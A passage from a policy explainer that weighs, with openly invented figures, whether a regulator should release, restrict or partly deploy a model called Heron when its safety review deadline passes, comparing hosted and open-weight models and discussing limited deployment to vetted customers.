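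Whether starting or waiting does less harm depends on the cost of waiting and on how much damage an unsafe model could do before anyone stopped it. Suppose another month of review would cost Larch and its customers $50 million but would certainly show whether Heron was unsafe. If an unsafe Heron would do $5 billion of damage before anyone stopped it, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1 percent. If Larch could detect misuse and switch Heron off after $200 million of damage, the break-even chance would be 25 percent. If Heron were an open-weight model, nobody could switch it off, and if the damage then reached $50 billion, the break-even chance would be 0.1 percent.

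The figures are invented, but they show why one default may not suit every model. Release makes more sense for a hosted model whose developer has proved it can detect misuse and shut the model down quickly, while restriction does for an open-weight model or one that could do irreversible harm within hours.

The office could also use limited deployment as the default. When the review deadline passed, Heron would go to a few hundred vetted customers while testing continued, much as GPT-5.6 went first to about 20 companies. Larch would earn some money, and the office would see how people used the model. The office would still need a second deadline for general release and published rules for choosing the customers. Otherwise officials could leave Heron in limited deployment indefinitely and decide which of Larch's customers got it.
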